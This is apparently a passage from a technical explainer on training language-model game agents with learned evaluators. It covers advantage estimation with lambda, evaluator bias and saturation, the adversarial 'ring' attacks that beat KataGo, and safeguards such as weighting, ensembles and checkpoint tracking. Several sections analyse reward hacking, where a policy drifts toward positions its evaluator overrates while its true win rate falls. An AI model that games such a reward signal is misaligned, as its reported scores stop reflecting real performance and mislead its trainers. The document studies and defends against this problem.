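A reverse curriculum keeps the final result as the reward but shortens the game. The agent first trains on positions a few turns from the end, then on earlier ones as it improves. The example agent in the first section gets each step right 90% of the time, so it completes a 40-step task in only 1.5% of attempts. If practice on the last 8 steps raises its accuracy there to 99%, it will complete the last 16 steps about 40% of the time. Training can keep moving the starting point back in this way, so the agent never has to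 learn from full-length attempts that succeed only 1.5% of the time.

The trainer needs a supply of late positions whose outcome is still open, because a group of rollouts from a decided position all end the same way. Those positions usually come from other players, which becomes a problem when the agents have to play from the start. When Liu and colleagues used such a schedule in Freeciv, the agents learned to run civilizations they took over but still built poor ones themselves. They had learned little about the opening from late positions, and when they finally played it, the result was again 120 turns away.

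### Is learning from results inherently harder?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from correct rewards for every step with learning from only the total reward for each rollout. They prove that learning from totals is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the length of the task.

The theorem concerns learning from a fixed collection of rollouts, and it assumes that the collection covers what good policies do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) identifies the condition as bounded state-action concentrability, which in its usual form requires

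$$\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$ under consideration. Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often that policy reaches position $s$ and plays $a$, and $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ is how often the collection contains the same pair. If a good policy plays a certain sacrifice in 1% of games and the data contain it in 0.1%, the ratio is 10.

Covering single moves is enough, which is surprising because an outcome belongs to a whole game. The theorem rules out the penalty that would arise if the data had to contain whole games like those of the good policy. If that policy were twice as likely as the data to choose each of its 40 moves, its complete games could be $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times rarer in the data than under the policy.

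A polynomial factor can still mean many more training examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* derives a ratio of about $n/\ln n$ for a related problem, in which a verifier must learn which of $n$ steps went wrong. Learning from final answers takes 6.7 times as many examples at 20 steps, about 11 times as many at 40 and 21.7 times as many at 100. The two results are compatible because this ratio grows more slowly than $n$.

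Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal step reward. This resembles the shaping theorem. Over a game, a fixed player's true advantages add up, on average, to the agent's win rate minus that player's. An evaluator's estimates have this property only if they are accurate. Likewise, their theorem comparing totals with step rewards assumes that the step rewards are correct.

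The theorem concerns only how much data is needed, so it doesn't show that GRPO or any other practical method uses the data well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that the gaps seen in experiments probably come from limits of the algorithms. The theorem also assumes that the data covers the good moves, whereas an agent in training has to find them itself. If the agent loses every game, its total rewards give it no guidance.

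## How do the evaluator's mistakes reach the policy?

However many games the agent plays, an evaluator's estimates can keep favoring a move that wins less often, whereas the noise in final results averages out over enough games. How much this misleads training depends on the share of each update that comes from the estimates, which is easy to calculate from the advantage formula that Liu and colleagues used in Freeciv.

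### Where the error enters

Let $V(s)$ be the agent's true expected result from position $s$, with its current policy and its actual opponent, and let $e(s)$ be the evaluator's error, so that $\Phi(s) = V(s) + e(s)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^V_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\lambda^{j-t-1}e(s_j) - e(s_t).$$

The first term, $\hat{A}^V_t$, is the advantage that exact estimates would give, and it is correct on average. The last term, $e(s_t)$, is the same for every move available in $s_t$, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. Only the middle term can push the policy in a wrong direction. It is a weighted sum of the evaluator's errors in the positions after the move, with the most weight on the nearest ones. The weights add up to $1-\lambda^{T-t}$, and the final result has the remaining weight, $\lambda^{T-t}$.

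| $\lambda$ | Result's weight, 5 decisions left | 20 decisions left | 40 decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analyzed this formula in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), while training simulated robots to walk. They considered bias worse than noise because more data reduces noise but may never remove bias.

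Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the evaluator's error harmless on average, but it also removes most of the evaluator's help. The trainer then subtracts the same estimate from the result of every game that passes through a position, so it still needs about 400 games to distinguish the sound move from the weak one in the first section's example. An evaluator speeds learning when the trainer uses its estimates in place of outcomes not yet observed, and those estimates also carry its errors into the policy.

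Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, saw both sides of this trade-off in simulated robot control. On four of their five tasks, they fitted value estimates to the results of earlier agents and used them in two ways. Using the estimates as a potential in ordinary reward shaping, which preserves the best policy, made learning slower than no shaping, though they attribute part of this to the changed scale of the rewards. Setting $\lambda$ below 1, which replaces part of the later reward with the estimates, sped up learning. For a hopping robot, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98. On a swimming task, however, the faster method may have settled on a worse solution.

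The effect of an evaluator's error depends on how long it lasts as well as its size. Suppose a weak move with a true value of 0.40 leads to positions that the evaluator overrates by 0.15, while its estimates after a sound move worth 0.50 are exact. At $\lambda = 0$, the weak move looks 0.05 better than the sound one as soon as it is played. At $\lambda = 0.9$, an error that lasts $m$ turns adds $0.15(1-0.9^m)$ to the weak move's credit. If the error lasts one turn, it adds only 0.015. If it lasts 11 turns or more, it adds more than the true gap of 0.10, and training favors the weak move.

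### How much a small error can cost

Suppose an agent always plays the top-rated move, and every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the value under perfect play. The evaluator may underrate the best move by $\epsilon$ and overrate another by $\epsilon$, so the agent can lose up to $2\epsilon$ on each turn. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent can lose up to 0.8 of a win over 40 turns.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, proved that losses of this kind can really occur. They constructed a problem in which an agent that follows such estimates one step at a time loses at least on the order of

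$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon.$$

The estimates in their construction are all close to the truth but put the actions in the wrong order. If the agent instead optimizes its play over $k$ steps and uses the estimate only at the end of them, the loss is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\epsilon.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\epsilon$ falls from 99 when training looks one step ahead to 9.5 at ten steps and 2.0 at forty. Looking further ahead makes the problem harder to learn, which is why the trainer wanted an evaluator. Sun and colleagues conclude that training needs to look only one step ahead with a perfect evaluator, and further with a worse one.

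Cheng and colleagues alter the game by giving the agent $r + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on each turn, where $r$ is the real reward and $\Phi(s')$ is the estimate for the next position, and by lowering the discount factor to $\lambda\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the total is the same weighted average of later estimates and the final result that Liu and colleagues use. They prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one is exactly the sum of regret, which measures how far the policy falls short in the altered game, and bias, which comes from solving the altered game instead of the real one. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the altered game easier to learn but can increase the bias.

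If the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of perfect-play values, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\epsilon.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, this bound is about $119\epsilon$, which is uninformative for a win/loss game once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.01. A second bound is more informative because it separates underestimates, which do harm on the positions that the best policy would pass through, from overestimates, which do harm on the positions that the trained policy reaches. In a game with 40 later positions and the same settings, underestimates of 0.05 all along the best path add at most 0.045 to the bound. Estimates that exceed the altered game's best value by 0.05 all along the agent's path add at most 0.16, so overestimates are the greater danger by this measure.

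The theorem also implies that adding a constant to every estimate is harmless, but it assumes a game that never ends. When a game does end, the result replaces the estimate and the offset disappears. If the evaluator rates every unfinished position 0.10 too high, then at $\lambda = 0.9$ a line with 20 decisions left gets 0.088 of extra credit and a line with 5 left gets 0.041, so training would slightly favor longer games.

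### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose an evaluator's errors are independent from position to position, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 100 similar positions, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.005. If the evaluator instead overrates all 100 by 0.05, the average error stays at 0.05, and more games make the agent learn this error more reliably. Evaluating the same position repeatedly doesn't reduce the error in either case, because most evaluators return the same number each time. Eight rollouts that start from one position and choose the same move therefore all get the same error.

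The Go model tuned by Chen, Deng and Paullada makes a consistent error by overrating moves that only look like capture threats. They also asked the model to label each move. When it wrongly labelled the false threat as a real one, it preferred that move in 91% of its clear choices, compared with 50% when it labelled the move correctly. This doesn't prove that the label caused the preference. But an agent rewarded with these estimates would probably learn to make false threats, because it would get more credit for them than for sound moves.

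Consistent errors can come from the evaluator's inputs. When Liu and colleagues showed their Freeciv judge only the score numbers, it got 84% of ordinary pairs right but only 11% of scoreboard traps. When they hid the scores and showed it everything else, it got 69% of the traps right. Errors can also come from the training labels. The judge trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments repeated that model's mistakes about traps.

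The visible score may become less reliable as games get longer. Its average correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn Freeciv games and 0.12 in 80-turn games. Liu and colleagues had only ten games of each length, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern is general, this evaluator is least accurate in long games, where per-turn credit is most needed.

### Choosing the highest estimate

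Even if the evaluator's errors average out over all positions, they don't average out over the moves the agent picks, because it picks the move with the highest estimate. Suppose every legal move is worth exactly 0.50 and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The move with the highest estimate probably has a large positive error.

| Moves compared | Average estimate for the top-rated move | True value |
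|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 35, as in a typical chess position | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 225, as on an empty Gomoku board | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The agent loses nothing here because the moves are equally good. If one of the 35 chess moves is worth 0.60 instead, the evaluator ranks it first only 47% of the time, compared with 92% in the earlier calculation with two moves and the same gap.

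Q-learning passes the overestimate backward because its target is the highest estimated value in the next position. If that value is 0.61, the estimates one turn earlier will be centered on 0.61, and the highest of 35 will be about 0.71. In a two-player game, the opponent picks the moves that look worst for the agent, which pushes the estimates down. Errors in neighboring positions are also rarely independent. Still, taking the maximum of noisy values tends to produce overestimates.

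Policy-gradient methods don't explicitly choose the action with the highest estimated value, but over many updates they shift the policy toward it. Suppose an agent plays a certain gambit in 1% of its games. It wins 30% of those games and 50% of the others, but the evaluator gives the gambit a 70% chance of winning and is right about everything else. Before training, the evaluator's average error is only 0.004, which most tests would miss. If the agent learns from the estimates alone, it will end up playing the gambit almost every time. Its estimated win rate will rise from 50.2% to about 70%, while its true win rate will fall from 49.8% to about 30%.

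Researchers first measured this divergence carefully in language models that write answers to prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements. They then optimized answers against the smaller models. The score from the imitation kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the top-rated one, the gain in true score followed

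$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger imitation models, and those trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline.

In those experiments, each answer was a single action with no game after it. The same cause applies to games, because the policy changes during training and reaches positions that the evaluator's training data may hardly cover. No one has published such a rise and fall for a language-model agent trained on a game evaluator. The Freeciv runs had only 12 iterations in each phase, which may be too few for the pattern to appear.

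### A stronger player in the evaluator's place

An estimate can be accurate for one player and wrong for another. Suppose a sharp attacking line wins 90% of the time for an expert and 30% for the agent, while a plain line wins 70% for the expert and 60% for the agent. An engine whose ratings are based on expert play gives the sharp line 0.9 and the plain one 0.7. An agent that follows these ratings halves its chance of winning, from 60% to 30%.

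At $\lambda = 0.9$, the outcome depends on when the agent goes wrong. Suppose the estimates stay at the expert's level for $m$ turns and then drop, on average, to the agent's true chances because the engine has seen its mistakes. The average credit before subtracting the baseline is

$$0.3 + 0.6(1-0.9^m) \quad\text{for the sharp line,}\qquad 0.6 + 0.1(1-0.9^m) \quad\text{for the plain line.}$$

The plain line gets more credit than the sharp line if the drop comes within eight turns, and less if it comes later. Estimates that assume expert play are therefore most misleading for plans whose difficulties come late.

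Whether this is a mistake depends on what the agent can learn. The bias defined by Cheng and colleagues is zero when the estimates are exact for perfect play, because an agent that fully learned the altered game would also play the real one perfectly. A trainer may therefore accept some losses in the sharp line if the agent is likely to master it. A small language model that stops improving while it is still far weaker than the engine may never stop losing in that line.

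A weaker continuation player doesn't necessarily make a worse evaluator. In a ten-position example by Cheng and colleagues, the best route begins with a penalty, and a short-sighted player turns back toward a small reward nearby. A random player does even worse from the starting position. Yet at $\lambda = 0.5$, the learner reached the best policy using the random player's values but not the short-sighted player's. The random player's values were low, but they rose and fell in roughly the right places.

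The Freeciv judge was trained on both bot replays and the agent's own games, so it estimates a mixture of the bots' prospects and the agent's. Liu and colleagues didn't test how much this mixing affected the trained agent. A clean test would label the same positions twice, once using the bots' continuations and once using the agent's, and train one agent on each set of labels.

### Estimates that stop moving

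Suppose an engine rates a won position at 0.99, but the agent still blunders and would win from there only 80% of the time if it delayed. A move that wins at once is then worth 0.20 more than a quiet move. The engine's estimate rises by 0.01 after the winning move and doesn't change after the quiet one, so at $\lambda = 0$ the training signal favors the winning move by only a twentieth of the true difference.

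At $\lambda = 0.9$, later results correct the credit slightly. If the estimate stays at 0.99 for 20 turns after the quiet move and the agent then wins 80% of the time, the quiet move gets an average credit of −0.02, against +0.01 for the winning move. The gap is about 0.03, a sixth of the true gap. Training therefore favors finishing the game, but so weakly that noise can easily hide the difference.

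Language-model evaluators can saturate too. The tuned Go model's predictions cluster near 0% and 100%, as KataGo's labels do. Even when one of two moves was plainly bad, the model put the two on opposite sides of 50% in fewer than a quarter of comparisons, often because it rated both as nearly certain wins or both as nearly certain losses.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves a general version of the saturation problem for language models. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, training is very slow, and a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can do better. The spread also depends on the policy, so a good evaluator for one agent may be a poor one for another.

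### Blind spots in a superhuman engine

KataGo plays far better than any human, which makes it an obvious choice of evaluator for Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo to find positions it evaluates incorrectly. The attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters, and they learned from the actual results of their games.

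The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the team blocked early passing, a second attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo lost 97% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. This second attacker lost to human amateurs.

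For most of these games, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. An error this large and long-lasting is the worst case for the advantage formula, because at $\lambda = 0.9$ a capture 40 turns later has almost no influence on the move that made it possible. An agent trained on KataGo's estimates could receive nearly the maximum score for building a ring that would later be captured. If the attackers had learned from those estimates instead of real results, KataGo would have rated them as losing through most of the games they won.

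A member of the team learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since used it against several other strong Go programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

KataGo's developers began to repair the problem in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with a modest amount of search. After further training against the repaired network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

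Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. The first was to alternate nine times between training the attacker and the defender. The second was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

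| Defended program | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
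| After nine rounds of attack and defense | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks take more compute, and extra search often helped. But each defense worked mainly against the attacks already in its training data. Small changes in the shape of the ring, which human players handle easily, defeated it again. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

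*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. The researchers used these existing games and did not train a new attacker against their network. In the other studies, testing on existing games made earlier repairs look complete when they weren't.

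These experiments show that a very strong evaluator can have large errors that ordinary play rarely reveals, but not that an agent in training would find them. The attackers trained only to find such errors, and training the ring attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An agent whose opponents never attack rings might build them safely, and KataGo's estimates would then be right for its games.

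### What language-model game agents have shown

The evidence from language models is strongest for the evaluators and weakest for the policies trained on them.

| Link in the argument | Evidence from language models in games |
|---|---|
| Evaluators misjudge whole kinds of position | Shown in Go and Freeciv |
| An evaluator inherits errors from its labels | Shown in Freeciv, with one training run per label source |
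| Poor estimates produce a weaker policy | Consistent with the Freeciv results, but not isolated |
| Training leads the agent into overrated positions until its true results fall | Inferred from reward models for text |
| Assuming a stronger player makes the agent choose lines it can't handle | Inferred from the formula |
| Saturated estimates leave the agent poor at finishing won games | Inferred; a chess network without reinforcement learning showed similar behavior |

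The Freeciv opening comes closest to testing the third link directly. If each game turn is one decision, the final score's weight at turn 20 is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so an agent trained on the judge alone learns its opening almost entirely from the judge's unreliable early estimates. The formula therefore predicts poor openings, which fits this agent's last place over the full game. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge pushed the agent toward bad openings or gave it too little information to learn good ones. To find out, a trainer could replay the openings that the judge came to rate higher and compare their actual results with those of the openings the agent gave up.

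## How can the evaluator's influence be limited and checked?

A trainer who can't remove an evaluator's mistakes can limit how much those mistakes change the policy, usually by giving up some of the speed the evaluator provides.

### Giving the evaluator less weight

The simplest limit is to mix the evaluator's credit for a move with credit from the final result. Suppose the sound move is again worth 0.50 and the weak one 0.40, but a mistaken evaluator rates the weak move 0.05 higher. If the evaluator's credit has weight $w$ and the result has weight $1-w$, the sound move's average lead is

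$$0.10(1-w) - 0.05w = 0.10 - 0.15w.$$

Training therefore favors the sound move whenever $w$ is below two-thirds. The next table repeats the first section's calculation of how many games it takes to distinguish the sound move's lead from noise.

| Source of credit | Sound move's average lead | Games needed for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.10 | about 200 |
| Half result, half exact evaluator | 0.10 | about 50 |
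| Half result, half mistaken evaluator | 0.025 | about 800 |

At half weight, an exact evaluator makes learning four times faster than with no evaluator. The mistaken evaluator no longer reverses the preference at that weight, but it still makes learning four times slower than with no evaluator.

In CAST, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban with different weights $\alpha$ on the solver's score, and 0.1 worked best. With a smaller weight, the agent learned slowly and levelled off lower, much as it did with end-of-game rewards alone. With a larger weight, success on validation puzzles rose quickly, peaked early and then fell.

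The solver is almost always right, so its mistakes probably didn't cause this decline. The CAST theory suggests instead that a large weight on the solver's term, which also makes the policy less random, may stop the agent from trying alternatives before it can follow the solver's route. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

CAST brings the solver's term and the term from the result to a similar scale, so with a weight of 0.1 the solver's term is typically about a tenth as large. But when the agent loses all eight games in a group, the result's term is zero and the whole update comes from the solver, so a small weight limits the evaluator's influence least in that case.

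### Keeping one score from dominating

Most Sokoban moves change the number of remaining moves by one or not at all. A push that makes the puzzle unsolvable would change it by infinity, so CAST caps the penalty at the number of moves that remained. It then applies

$$h(x) = \frac{\operatorname{asinh}(x)}{\text{RMS}}, \qquad \operatorname{asinh}(x) = \ln\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right),$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the compressed scores in the batch, a measure of their typical size.

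Suppose a batch contains 19 good moves and one fatal push with 20 moves remaining.

| Treatment | Each good move | Fatal push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +1 | −20 |
| Rescaled only | +0.22 | −4.37 |
| Compressed, then rescaled | +0.74 | −3.10 |

The raw penalty is larger than the credit for all 19 good moves combined. Rescaling alone keeps that ratio and cuts each good move's credit to 0.22, compared with 1 in a batch without the fatal push. After compression, the penalty is only about four times the credit for one good move.

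On Sokoban, removing the compression did the most harm. The agent learned more slowly and stayed weaker throughout. Removing the rescaling made little difference at first, but progress later stalled and then dipped. The drawback of compression is that the penalty for a push that loses the game is only as large as the reward for a few good moves, so the agent has to learn how much worse the push is from losing the game. Rescaling also keeps the solver's scores at the same typical size throughout training, so their influence doesn't fade as the agent improves.

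### Raising lambda

Raising $\lambda$ also gives the final result more weight. In the previous section's example, an overestimate of 0.15 had to last 11 turns to reverse the agent's preference at $\lambda = 0.9$. It would have to last 22 turns at 0.95 and 110 turns at 0.99, which is longer than most board games. These figures assume that $\lambda$ applies once per turn, as it does in the method of Ren and colleagues. However, a higher $\lambda$ also adds more noise from the result.

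Liu and colleagues used 0.9 in all their Freeciv runs, so their results don't show whether a higher value would have helped. Some related evidence comes from *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to operate mobile devices and has to assign a value to tasks that stop before they are finished. Assigning zero, which is often too low but has a predictable error, led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the critic's estimate.

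### Fading the evaluator out

An evaluator helps most while the agent almost never wins, so a trainer can start with a large weight on the evaluator's rewards and lower it as game results become informative. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) illustrates why this might work with a task where a model must produce an exact target text. A model that succeeded about 0.5% of the time failed to learn from a reward for exact matches, but a reward for getting close raised its success rate to nearly 50%. A better-prepared model did worse with the reward for closeness than with the reward for exact matches, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as exact matches.

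How quickly an extra reward fades during training can affect the results. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) reduces a bonus linearly by multiplying it by $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trains models to answer questions using retrieved documents, a linear schedule did worst, with accuracy 2.35 points lower on average. The extra reward seems to have faded too early. *LaGEA* (2025), on robot control, lowers the weight as the agent's success rate rises. That seems safer for a new game, where nobody knows how long the agent will need help, but none of these experiments faded out a win estimate in a long game.

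Fading also can't correct the evaluator's errors about moves that the agent has stopped playing. If the evaluator's rewards have trained the agent to choose a bad gambit in 99% of games, only one game in 100 provides evidence about the alternatives.

A critic that learns from the agent's own games needs the opposite schedule, because its first estimates are random. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go network called QZero by Q-learning. In three attempts to bootstrap from the start, the network's outputs collapsed to a single value. All three attempts that began with training on real game results and then switched to bootstrapping succeeded.

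### Refreshing the reference positions

Liu and colleagues keep the Freeciv judge fixed during training but regularly replace its reference positions. They make a replacement only if the new potential has a rank correlation of at least 0.2 with the final scores of the next 40 games.

This test is lenient. With 40 games, a potential unrelated to the result would reach 0.2 at a given turn about one time in ten. One of the two checks is easy to pass because it comes at the last decision, when the final score is nearly settled. The test also doesn't compare the new set with the old one, so a worse set can replace a better one.

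The choice of references matters even when the judge doesn't change. In one run, the wider set changed the trend from −0.06 to +0.06 points per iteration, a difference of about 1.4 points over the 12 iterations of a phase. In the other run, the two trends were closer, at 0.10 and 0.16. The difference may arise because the lowest score in the narrower set was 7, so no position could have a potential below 7. An agent heading for 5 points therefore lost no credit by making its position worse.

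### Retraining the evaluator on the agent's games

If the evaluator ranks positions wrongly, the trainer has to retrain it on new results, because new reference positions can't correct the ranking. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces over-optimization to the growing difference between the policy's current outputs and those the reward model learned from. Retraining after every update would address this, but it takes too much computation.

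Retraining the evaluator in rounds takes fewer resources. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tests this with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks. In each round, the current agent plays 10,000 games, an evaluator learns action values from the results, and the agent then trains on those values. A penalty keeps the agent close to the policy that played the games, where the evaluator should be most accurate. Success on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9% after the first round, 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. Success levelled off within each round, and retraining the evaluator allowed further progress.

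AlphaZero runs this loop continuously. It plays itself, trains its value network on the results, and uses the improved network in the next games. If the network overrates a kind of position, the program tends to enter such positions and loses more often than predicted, and training then lowers the estimate.

Underrated moves are harder to correct because the agent avoids them. Suppose a sacrifice wins 60% of the time but the evaluator gives it 30%, and the agent plays it in 1% of games. A phase of 768 games, as in Freeciv, would include about eight games with the sacrifice, so its measured win rate would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

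The loop can also keep an error that both players share, such as KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. To repair it, KataGo's main developer had to hand-pick training positions from games played by the attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained. The developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues then trained another attack that worked. Retraining on the agent's own games therefore has to include some positions and opponents that the agent wouldn't choose.

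### Combining several evaluators

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways to combine evaluators. The trainer can use the lowest estimate, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Both work only if the evaluators make different mistakes.

Suppose three evaluators rate a false capture threat at 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, when its true value is 0.30. They rate an unusual but sound move at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, when its true value is 0.60. The false threat's average rating is 0.10 higher. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average increases that lead to 0.25, because all three evaluators overrate the threat by similar amounts and its ratings therefore vary less than those of the sound move.

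Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze this problem. If each of $J$ evaluators has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average estimate's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators' scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.039, and averaging more can't reduce it below 0.035. The scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share, so a trainer needs outside evidence, which in a game can come from playing the position out.

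One experiment used five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The best single model chose a correct answer 9 times, the plain average 12 times, and the average with a disagreement penalty 13 times, so the penalty made no measurable difference. In a separate test, four models reduced the error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

A large penalty can also stop the agent from exploring. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compares weights of 0, 10 and 50 for a penalty on the reward model's uncertainty. A weight of 10 worked best, and at 50 the policy failed to learn.

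In Freeciv, an ensemble of general language models would probably do little good, because the six untuned models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly made the same mistake about scoreboard traps. Combining an engine with a model trained on game results is more promising because their errors have different sources. Each added evaluator also has to score every turn, which takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large language model.

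### A test for a new game

A trainer can check a new evaluator in five steps:

1. **Replay saved positions.** Save about 100 positions from all stages of the agent's recent games, including several from the same start. Finish the game 16 times from each position, with the agent itself as the continuation player, and average the results. If a typical position has 20 of the agent's turns left, this takes 32,000 turns. At 28 seconds each, that is about ten days of play, or four hours with 64 games running at once.
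2. **Measure the ranking.** At each stage of the game, compare the evaluator's ranking with the replay results, especially for positions from the same start. Report its accuracy on scoreboard traps and ordinary pairs separately, next to that of the visible score. With 16 win/loss games per position, only differences above about 0.35 stand out clearly from the noise, so close pairs need more replays.
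3. **Train matched agents.** Start one run with the evaluator and another with only the end-of-game reward, from the same checkpoint and with the same budget. Count the games used to build the evaluator as part of its budget. Repeat both runs with several random seeds. The Freeciv judge's lead over the end-of-game reward in the 80-turn phase had a standard error of 1.8 points with three seeds, and halving that would take about twelve.
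4. **Test against new opponents.** Judge both agents by their final results against opponents that neither met in training. Detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 45% takes about 800 games per agent. Don't use the evaluator's own score, or a measure such as centipawn loss if it comes from the engine that supplied the rewards.
5. **Track the estimate and the result.** Every few updates, play games from a fixed set of positions and plot the evaluator's average estimate next to the actual win rate. A constant gap may be a harmless offset, but if the estimate rises while the win rate falls, stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

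The fourth step needs new opponents as well as new starting positions. Liu and colleagues tested their Freeciv agents on 45 new games, but against the same kind of built-in bots as in training. Liu and Wang measured QZero's progress against its own earlier versions, then tested it against people on a Go server, where its rank settled at 5 dan. The games against people are stronger evidence, because a program can learn to beat its earlier versions while keeping weaknesses they all share.

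Choudhury observed the fifth step's warning sign when training continued past 400 steps. The agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the evaluator's score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several evaluators on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose, so comparing them gave no warning. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one mathematics model trained with step-by-step rewards collapsed quickly, in fewer than 50 iterations.

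Choudhury notes that measuring the true success rate is hard at scale. It is easier in games, where the rules determine the winner. A trainer who plays whole games already has results against the training opponents, while one who grades single moves or stops games early has to play extra games to get them. If the evaluator's score and the win rate diverge, the trainer can replay the positions whose estimates rose most to look for positions the evaluator overrates, then add the results to the evaluator's next training set.
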